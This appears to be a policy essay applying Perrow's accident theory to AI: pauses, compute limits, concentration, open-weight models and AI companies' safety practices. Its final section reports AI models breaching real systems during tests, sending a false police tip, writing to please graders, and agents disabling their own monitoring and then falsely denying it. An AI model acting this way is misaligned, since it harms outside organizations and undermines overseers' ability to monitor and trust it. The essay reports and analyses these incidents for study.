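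Many experts think superintelligence could do much more harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent. They also cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization. Nearly all the victims would be bystanders and future generations, the groups Perrow cared about most.

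The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan disagree. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent and expect people and organizations to stay in control of advanced AI. They accept that AI will cause accidents and that people will misuse it, but think these dangers call for quite different remedies.

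Perrow's scoring is so rough that much of this disagreement doesn't change the result. A 10 percent chance of killing 8 billion people means an expected 800 million deaths. Someone who thinks Hubinger is wrong by a factor of 100 would put the chance at 1 in 1,000. That still means an expected 8 million deaths, nearly 3,000 times the number that Our World in Data assumes for Chernobyl and Fukushima together, so they should still put superintelligence in Perrow's worst class. To take it out of that class, they would have to think, as Kapoor and Narayanan do, that the imagined accident makes little sense.

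They could point out that Perrow also put recombinant DNA in his worst class and that the fear proved exaggerated. But biologists could test recombinant DNA on mice, while an equivalent test of a superintelligence would require building one.

On the other axis, giving up today's models would be a major loss because so many people already use them. Superintelligence, like mirror bacteria, doesn't yet supply anything people depend on. Society could go on using existing models, along with narrower systems built for single jobs, such as predicting protein shapes. How much society would lose by stopping there depends on how many of AI's potential benefits these systems could deliver. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If only much more capable models can do that, society would lose a great deal by stopping, but if today's models could do most of it with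 more time and effort, it would lose fairly little. It's hard to know in advance which is true.

### Matching the proposals to Perrow's groups

In October 2025, researchers and public figures published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and tens of thousands of people signed it. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This is Perrow's first option, abandoning the technology, except that the ban could be lifted. The statement goes further than the 2023 open letter, which sought a pause in giant AI experiments and got over 30,000 signatures, according to Shaastra's *Pause you leap*.

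Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an international agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would put such a ban into practice. It would limit the computation used to train a model, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Developers could train freely with less than 10²² FLOP, would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and couldn't train models above 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

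These three bands correspond closely to Perrow's three groups, but the top one starts low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the limit. The ban would therefore cover new models trained with no more compute than some that companies had already released by 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low.

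Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban some research, because developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount of computation. The research ban is probably the agreement's weakest part, because a new idea is much harder to detect than a building full of chips. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist yet. They also list its downsides, which include lost benefits, the loss of America's lead and some risk of authoritarian abuse.

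Amodei's proposals belong in Perrow's middle group. He wants to slow AI development without halting it, so that companies have time to make their models safe and outside evaluators have time to check them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve its successors. Like the recombinant DNA guidelines, these rules would let most work continue while people learned about the danger.

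Kapoor and Narayanan would tolerate AI and improve society's defenses against it. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend screening synthetic biology orders and helping hospitals, schools and power grids find their security flaws. These measures would help against attackers whether or not they use AI. They would help much less in an accident where people lose control of the AI itself, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider unlikely.

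| Worst accident | Cost of going without more capable AI | Perrow's group | Closest proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is a real possibility | Bearable | Abandon | The October 2025 statement; the ban on the largest training runs in Scher and colleagues' agreement |
| Extinction is a real possibility | Too high to accept | Restrict | Amodei's slower pace |
| Serious, but survivable | High | Tolerate and improve | Kapoor and Narayanan's stronger defenses |

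### Nageswaran and the burden of proof

V. Anantha Nageswaran, the Indian government's chief economic adviser, has used Perrow's theory to argue for a pause. His article *It's time to press pause*, published in the newspaper Mint on May 11, 2026, is mainly about AI agents that act on people's behalf.

He started from an experiment described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and control over computer files, and some of the researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases, including ones in which agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, gave away sensitive information and passed unsafe habits to one another. Several agents reported finishing a task when they hadn't.

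Nageswaran emphasized that nobody had predicted these failures and that some came from interactions too complicated to trace to any one design decision. He argued that regulations can only cover failures people know about, so "the burden of proof lies with deployment, not with restraint". He wanted long periods of adversarial testing in isolation before anyone used agents widely in high-stakes settings. In his view, companies shouldn't deploy the technology broadly in its current form if the tests showed that possible failures were too unpredictable and severe.

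He is right that networks of agents are complex in Perrow's sense. His claim that they are tightly coupled is less convincing. He writes that errors spread instantly, but one of his examples is a group of agents that wasted computing resources in a loop for nine days, which gave people plenty of time to switch them off. He also calls the 2008 financial crisis the best recent illustration of Perrow's theory, although Perrow rejected that use of it.

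Nageswaran says little about how hard AI agents would be to replace, which is the larger gap in the argument. Perrow was willing to keep aircraft, even though they fail in surprising ways, because their worst accidents are limited and they are hard to replace. An AI agent that might delete its owner's email is closer to an aircraft than to a nuclear reactor, but one that orders drugs for a whole hospital system deserves much more suspicion. So Nageswaran's argument supports strict limits on particular uses of AI better than it supports a general pause.

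His remedy also does not cover research. The accident at OpenAI began the day after his article appeared, during isolated training and tests much like the ones he recommended, so a rule that applies only to deployment would not have prevented it.

### Stopping until the conditions are understood

The high-reliability case for a pause rests on the rule Schulman describes, that operators stop when they reach conditions they haven't analyzed, so it doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of extinction. AI developers reach such conditions whenever they train a much more capable model, because they find out what it can do only afterwards. A strict version of the rule would stop them from training the next model until they understood the current one well enough to predict its behavior, however long that took.

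Amodei uses part of this reasoning. He wrote in September that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, and that this process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the models. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when nobody could say how to use the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, and he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting models to pursue the goals people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

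That is a sensible test for any pause, since an organization that learns nothing while it is stopped will face the same danger when it restarts. But Amodei doesn't accept the whole rule. In his second essay he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and argued that the right choices could make AI's risks very small.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory. The name would also suit much of the high-reliability school's advice. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. The high-reliability research supports this distinction, because the organizations the Berkeley group admired had long experience with technology they understood, and nobody has experience with superintelligence.

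### What a six-week delay achieves

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model and that a thief could copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement.

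The company also moved over 100 employees to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*.

Anthropic's pause resembles high-reliability practice in that it came before an accident, had a stated purpose, and made restarting depend on results. NASA, by contrast, kept flying the shuttle while it studied the damage. But Anthropic decides for itself whether the results are good enough, and it has stopped only one part of its work.

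In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the pretraining can use whatever the researchers have learned by the time it starts.

In the same model, waiting periods would do more. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model for research on improving AI. Keeping this up while AI was taking over AI research would delay AI that could fully automate that research by about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days Amodei has proposed would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months.

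Lifland says the estimates are very uncertain and that two or three days is probably slightly too low. His group also wants a much longer pause, so it has a reason to call this one small. Even so, Amodei himself said that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year.

But improving security first matters even if it barely delays the model, because better protection for the weights is useful only if it is in place before there is a new model to steal. People outside the company should ask what Anthropic fixed during the six-week delay, and whether it would have started in January anyway if the work had gone badly.

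### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a new version of the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the new version dropped this pledge and replaced the fixed trigger with more flexible responses.

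Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to the policy quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research. Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow down or pause together.

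The large advantage of a rule written in advance is that nobody has to decide in the middle of a panic whether to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which set in advance how far prices must fall before trading halts. A company that decides case by case has to make its most important safety decision when stopping would be most expensive.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He may well mean it, but the history of the space shuttle is a reason not to rely on such a promise. NASA's managers would presumably also have stopped if they had believed the next launch would kill the crew, but the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described kept them from believing it. A fixed trigger works even when the people in charge have gradually come to accept a danger.

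But a trigger is of little use if the company will remove it when it becomes inconvenient, and Anthropic did roughly that in February. A law would be much harder to drop, so the change is a better argument for binding rules than for asking Anthropic to promise again.

### If rivals carry on

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow wrote that American investors in genetic engineering could object that strict safety rules would drive the industry to Japan. He replied that the public would get the same benefits from Japanese products as from American ones, and that a smaller chance of catastrophe would more than make up for American companies' financial losses.

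This answer works where the harm stays local and the benefits are for sale. An explosion at a factory in Osaka doesn't kill anyone in Ohio, and a drug discovered with Chinese AI would work on American patients. The answer fails when the harm crosses borders. Perrow's own example already had this problem, because a dangerous organism from a Japanese laboratory could have spread to America. Suppose two countries each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe that would reach everyone. If one country stops, the risk to its citizens falls only from about 2 percent to 1 percent, or by less if the other country speeds up.

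Perrow's answer also doesn't cover military power, which a country can't just buy from its rival. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But being first is an advantage only if the winner can control what it has built, so a country would gain nothing by winning a race to build a superintelligence that nobody could control.

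Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, used numbers to illustrate the reasoning of a company in Anthropic's position. Suppose the company thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it leads and 60 percent if a rival does. Dropping out alone would then be a bad bet, but it might be worthwhile if it led to an agreement under which everyone slowed down. If such an agreement raised the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent, and could not happen unless the company dropped out, dropping out would need a more than 57 percent chance of bringing it about, which is a lot to expect from one company's withdrawal.

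This reasoning is weak because it relies on the company's opinion of itself. Every developer can believe that it's the careful one, and if they all do, they will all keep going. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that, as a result, the developers all move faster than any of them thinks wise.

The objection is much weaker against a short pause. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A six-week delay is much shorter than that lead, although Anthropic could lose its position among American companies, which are often only a few months apart. A decade-long pause would far outlast the lead, so other countries would have to join.

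Lifland's group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This answers the objection better than Perrow did, but it would use up part of the American lead on a negotiation that may fail.

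Whether an agreement could hold depends on what it tries to control. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear agreements could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, while the methods for building AI are well known and rivals can match the leading models within months. They recall that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software and eventually had to give up. Scher and colleagues in effect reply that training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips from a few suppliers.

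Governments have little chance of stopping the spread of models that anyone can download. They have a better chance of noticing someone building a much larger model, because that takes many chips, at least until new methods reduce the number needed. Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note.

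### What a pause would cost

A pause would also postpone AI's benefits, and some people would die before those benefits arrived. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Deaths from delay belong on Perrow's second axis, and they are as easy to overlook as the deaths from coal smoke were when Germany closed its reactors.

If more capable AI would save 10 million lives a year, each year of delay would result in 10 million preventable deaths, about one eight-hundredth of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 800, and a ten-year pause if it lowered it by more than 1 in 80. By this reasoning, someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks ten years of research would halve it should favor a ten-year pause, while someone who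 puts the whole risk at 1 in 1,000 should oppose even a one-year pause.

So a person can put superintelligence in Perrow's worst class and still reasonably oppose a long pause. But Perrow would also count future generations, which makes a pause easier to justify. A pause also does less harm if doctors and scientists can keep using existing models, as Scher and colleagues' agreement would allow, because it delays only the benefits that need a more capable model.

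Kapoor and Narayanan object to harms that a count of lives leaves out. They argue that restrictions on AI companies burden people who have done no harm, and deny the public access to AI to stop a few criminals. They also expect the restrictions to grow, because a government that wants to keep dangerous abilities scarce will need to control more and more models and research. This is a serious objection to an open-ended power to license AI, but it has less force against a limit on the largest training runs, which few organizations could afford anyway. Scher and colleagues' limits on chips and research, however, would affect many more people than those organizations.

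## Would spreading AI across more developers make it safer?

Perrow's advice to break up hazards is ambiguous for AI, because AI can be concentrated in at least four ways. A few companies may build the best models, a few may control the computing hardware, many users may depend on one model, and a single agent may have access to many systems. Perrow's reasoning supports reducing the last two. It is a poor argument for adding developers of the most dangerous models, because each new developer would have a complete copy of the hazard.

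### How concentrated is AI now?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 80 percent of the market for foundation models, the large models that other companies build products on. Other measures look quite different. In Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), the top four models on one index in September were closed, meaning people could use them only through the developer's own service or its partners. The next four were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, eight of the ten most used models in August were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and OpenRouter's customers probably shop around more than most.

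The hardware is more concentrated than the models, according to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on the British financial system. The paper also points out that dependence is hard to measure because a bank can't see from its own records how many other banks rely on the same model. Airbnb gives some idea of the scale at a single company. Its customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

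Market share can't measure permissions, because each company decides what its agents may do. But AI is increasingly being given more important work. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming part of the core functions of American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

### Many users, one model

If hospitals, banks and schools all use the same model, one fault can affect all of them at once, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a single point of failure. Spreading these institutions across ten unrelated models would limit how many of them any one fault could affect.

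A cheaper precaution is to keep a second company's model ready as a backup, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that most companies building on these models do so. This works well when a provider's service goes down, but less well when the model gives wrong answers, because the backup may give the same ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) summarizes research that found models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. A model can also inherit a larger model's weaknesses when developers train it on the larger model's outputs, a practice called distillation.

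*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that the measured similarity between models can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline. Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Both always get the 50 easy ones right, and each has a 60 percent chance on each of the 50 hard ones, so each scores about 80. If their mistakes fell at random across all the questions, both would be wrong on about 4, but both are wrong on about 8. An analyst who adjusts for difficulty would correctly say that the models have nothing in common beyond finding the same questions hard, but a hospital using one model to check the other would still miss twice as many mistakes as the scores suggest.

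In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan (2026) doubt that sharing an algorithm is as bad as people assume. They reject the quick analogy with a farmer who plants a single crop and loses it all to one disease, and they question whether a shared algorithm makes it more likely that the same person gets turned down everywhere. Raghavan had helped to start this line of research with a 2021 paper showing that a scoring rule can look best to each employer and still make everyone worse off when they all use it. Hedden and Raghavan are writing about decisions such as hiring and lending, though. The crop analogy is much better for a security flaw, since an attacker who finds one can use it against everyone running the model.

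Spreading AI across more companies would also limit corporate power, which mattered to Perrow at least as much. Perrow described how hundreds of American railroads had merged into four by 1910. Some regional lines had been safer and more efficient than the national ones, but the national companies bought them and neglected their innovations. A few AI companies could likewise buy or outspend a competitor with a safer design.

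### Copying multiplies the hazard

When an owner divides a stock of chlorine among ten sites, each site has a tenth of it, but when ten developers each have a fully capable model, every one of them has the whole hazard. Suppose each developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of the same worst accident.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one such accident in a year | Chance over thirty years | Largest single loss |
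|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 1 in 1,000 | 3 percent | The whole loss |
| Ten developers, independent risks | About 1 in 100 | 26 percent | The whole loss |
| Ten developers, half the risk shared | About 1 in 180 | 15 percent | The whole loss |
| Ten developers, each ten times as safe | About 1 in 1,000 | 3 percent | The whole loss |

With ten developers instead of one, the expected number of accidents rises tenfold, and the worst accident is just as bad. If half of each developer's risk comes from causes they all share, the chance of at least one accident is lower than if their risks were independent, but only because some of the accidents then happen together.

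Each of the ten developers would have to be ten times as safe as a single developer for the ten together to be no more dangerous. That seems unlikely, especially if they are racing each other.

The calculation leaves out what a sole developer might do with its power. If having ten developers instead of one raises the yearly chance of an accident from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, spreading the technology is worthwhile only if it prevents at least a 0.9 percent yearly chance of something equally bad, such as one company or its government taking control of everyone else. Some people think a monopoly is that dangerous, and if they are right, they have a real argument for more developers. But a law restraining the sole developer might reduce the same danger without adding nine more developers.

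### Resilience or nonproliferation

Kapoor and Narayanan think it's a mistake to rely on nonproliferation, which means keeping capable models in few hands. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call it "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint. If someone discovers a much cheaper way to train models, the policy fails all at once, and a society that hasn't prepared will suffer more. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, with defenses spread across society.

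Their best example is software security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, fixing flaws faster and paying people to report them. Governments didn't restrict computers. Automated tools that anyone can download have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders benefited more from these tools than attackers did because they had better access to their own systems.

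This reasoning resembles Perrow's in assuming that prevention will sometimes fail, but it calls for spreading defenses, whereas he wanted to shrink the hazard. If there are ten times as many accidents, defenses have to prevent 90 percent of the harm from each one just to keep the total the same. That may be possible for break-ins at banks, which can restore their records and compensate customers. It is much harder to imagine if people lose control of a very capable AI.

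Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses that don't depend on restricting access. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, says resilience is neglected because everyone shares its benefits while a few organizations pay for it. Mengesha wants AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies to file plans stating what they will do if a particular failure happens, but still thinks prevention is the better investment against threats to human survival.

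Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience is politically harder than nonproliferation. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can sometimes restrict a company. So a government could easily accept their argument against restrictions and then fail to pay for the defenses, leaving society with many copies of AI systems and little protection.

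### The Chinese models

Open-weight models are the best available test of the copying argument, because a developer who releases one gives everyone a complete copy. On November 20, 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it in other products without disclosing its origin. That makes a model harder to remove than the Chinese telecommunications equipment that Congress earlier set up a $5 billion program to replace.

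The chairs worry about dependence on China and about the spread of dangerous abilities. Their evidence on dependence comes mainly from the companies. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer anything. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

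The evidence on dangerous abilities is more troubling. In September, an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. The report also cites break-ins at several large South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

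The chairs conclude that it's no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. A five-month lag isn't very different from a six-month one, though. It matters more that neither gives defenders much time if one company needs six months to replace a single model.

The chairs' remedies deal better with dependence than with copying. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions. They also want an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, which would help companies find out what they depend on. But barring American companies from using a Chinese model doesn't stop a criminal from downloading it. The chairs also want a national effort to build American open-weight models, and attackers could strip the safeguards from those too.

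In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery agreed with the report that companies will overlook security to save money. The main arguments on the other side had already appeared in July in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by more than a hundred companies, including DoorDash and several large cloud providers. The signers argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Although many of the signers make money when customers run open models, they conceded that a developer loses control of a model after releasing it and that modified versions are hard to trace.

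Chinese officials and state media reject the accusations. Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson denied in September that Chinese companies had copied American technology. Xinhua's *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026) compares using open-weight models to building one's own house instead of renting. The comparison is fair for the copy a company already has, since no foreign supplier can switch it off, but weaker for future versions, which the developer can restrict or charge for.

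Open-weight models have so far done serious but recoverable harm, and a great many people benefit from them. That harm doesn't justify banning the models already available, which would be nearly impossible anyway. It does justify delaying the release of more dangerous ones, because a release can't be undone. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a mild version of this view, since they think testing before release can give defenders time to prepare.

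### Which concentrations to break up

Perrow's reasoning applies best to the permissions of a single agent. An agent that can read a company's email, pay its bills and change its servers can do all three kinds of damage in one failure. Splitting those permissions among three agents prevents this, provided the agents are really separate. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, likewise expect AI systems with few connections to other systems to pose less severe risks. Perrow saw another advantage in this kind of design because engineers can test each module separately. But the agents need separate ordinary equipment too, since the agents at OpenAI found one another through a shared package server.

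His reasoning also supports spreading users across different models, as long as someone checks whether the models fail together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* recommends that regulators examine how groups of models behave, because each company has a reason to choose the most capable model even if everyone would be safer with more variety.

For hardware, the answer depends on whether location or control is being spread. Putting data centers in several regions protects users from a local outage without creating a more dangerous model. Dividing control of large numbers of AI chips among many owners would weaken the chip companies and cloud providers, which Perrow would have liked, but it would also make any limit on training harder to enforce.

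Having more developers is a reasonable goal for models whose worst accident society could survive, because the gains in competition and variety can outweigh some extra accidents. This reasoning fails for a model that could cause a catastrophe by itself. Perrow advised abandoning hazards that nobody could divide or decentralize.

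## Can AI companies manage the danger themselves?

AI companies can manage part of the danger, and they got better at it during 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now search for their own failures, publish many of them, and sometimes stop work even when that requires a real sacrifice. But they often took months to tell outsiders about a failure, and the evaluators they have let in can't stop anything. METR concluded in an October review that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models couldn't yet do enough harm, which isn't a result of good management.

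### Finding the lost tool

The carrier crew knew to stop flying only because a sailor reported the lost tool. The equivalent at an AI company is an agent doing something nobody authorized. Often the only trace is a few lines that no person has read in the transcript of the agent's work, so the company has to search for its near misses.

Anthropic started such a search on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which a model had entered a real organization's systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search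 and tried to contact the affected organizations four days later. The two it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

That was quick, but the earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Before July, Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of transcripts after its tests ended. The three incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A random sample of 1 percent of the transcripts would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six, and a 10 percent sample would have missed them all slightly more than half the time. To find failures this rare, a company has to search every transcript, which is feasible when software reads them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search raised the count to four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

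OpenAI also publishes cases in which its agents misbehaved. It had published 19 by October 16, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

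In a similar incident in July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

A company may report an incident late because it didn't know what had happened, or because it knew and kept quiet. Better monitoring helps with the first problem, and the second calls for a legal deadline. In both cases, the people who run the affected system have no reason to look for damage or fix the weakness until the report arrives.

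Employees also have to expect that honesty won't hurt them. Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem" approach, in which investigators look for causes instead of culprits. It has also been fairly open about its lapses. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's own assessment of its risks, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its misuse filters that it had overlooked for eleven months. In the same assessment, the company described an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

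The industry has no shared place to send such reports. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham et al., 2026) recommends an anonymous, no-fault system like the one that pilots and air traffic controllers use. The July search supports this recommendation. Anthropic searched its transcripts because OpenAI had disclosed an accident of its own. Otherwise, Anthropic's incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

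### Doubting the first explanation

High-reliability theorists advise organizations to distrust the first explanation that fits. On July 30, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and its newest model had stopped after recognizing that its target was real. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company also wrote to Congress that the cause was best understood as a misconfiguration, and later retreated from that claim.

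A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In an experiment Anthropic reported in September, its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and the model still attacked. The company now described the models' actions as misaligned, though narrow in scope, and found no attempt at concealment.

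The first explanation was therefore incomplete. It was also convenient, because a wrong network setting is much easier to fix than a model's willingness to do harm. To its credit, Anthropic kept testing that explanation and published a result that undercut it, whereas NASA's engineers had been quicker to believe they had fixed the O-rings.

OpenAI was also frank about what it didn't know. On October 20 it described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI suggested that the agents might only have been too persistent, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Admitting this gives the company a reason to keep looking for one.

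### Halting work after an anomaly

Anthropic stopped work several times in 2026, sometimes when no accident had occurred. In February it noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model seemed to be learning to please whoever graded it. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a point before the behavior appeared.

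In April the company froze changes to its training environments (the tasks and scoring rules models practice on) for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and returned them to use only after fixing them. After the July discoveries, the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and kept its higher-risk training environments switched off for several weeks.

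The February decision is the best example of high-reliability practice at an AI company so far. Anthropic stopped even though the signal was weak, nobody had been hurt, and stopping had a downside. The April freeze is less impressive because Anthropic had been producing new environments faster than it could vet them and had let a backlog build up. A nuclear plant should slow down as soon as its inspectors fall behind. Some of Anthropic's reviewers also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. People who see many warnings can easily start to treat them as noise, as NASA did with the foam.

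Anthropic also tended to fix the part that had failed. In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. That effort largely missed the tests that outside partners ran, where the next incidents happened. The company then tightened its cybersecurity tests, but models were also taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

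This general precaution came about eleven weeks after the July discoveries. Weick and Sutcliffe's first principle is that a lapse may be a symptom of something wrong with the whole system, which gave a reason to suspend access everywhere in July and restore it test by test. That would have delayed a lot of harmless research, but only until each test had been checked.

OpenAI made a broad change sooner after its own accident, though it had much more to fix. On August 18 it said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

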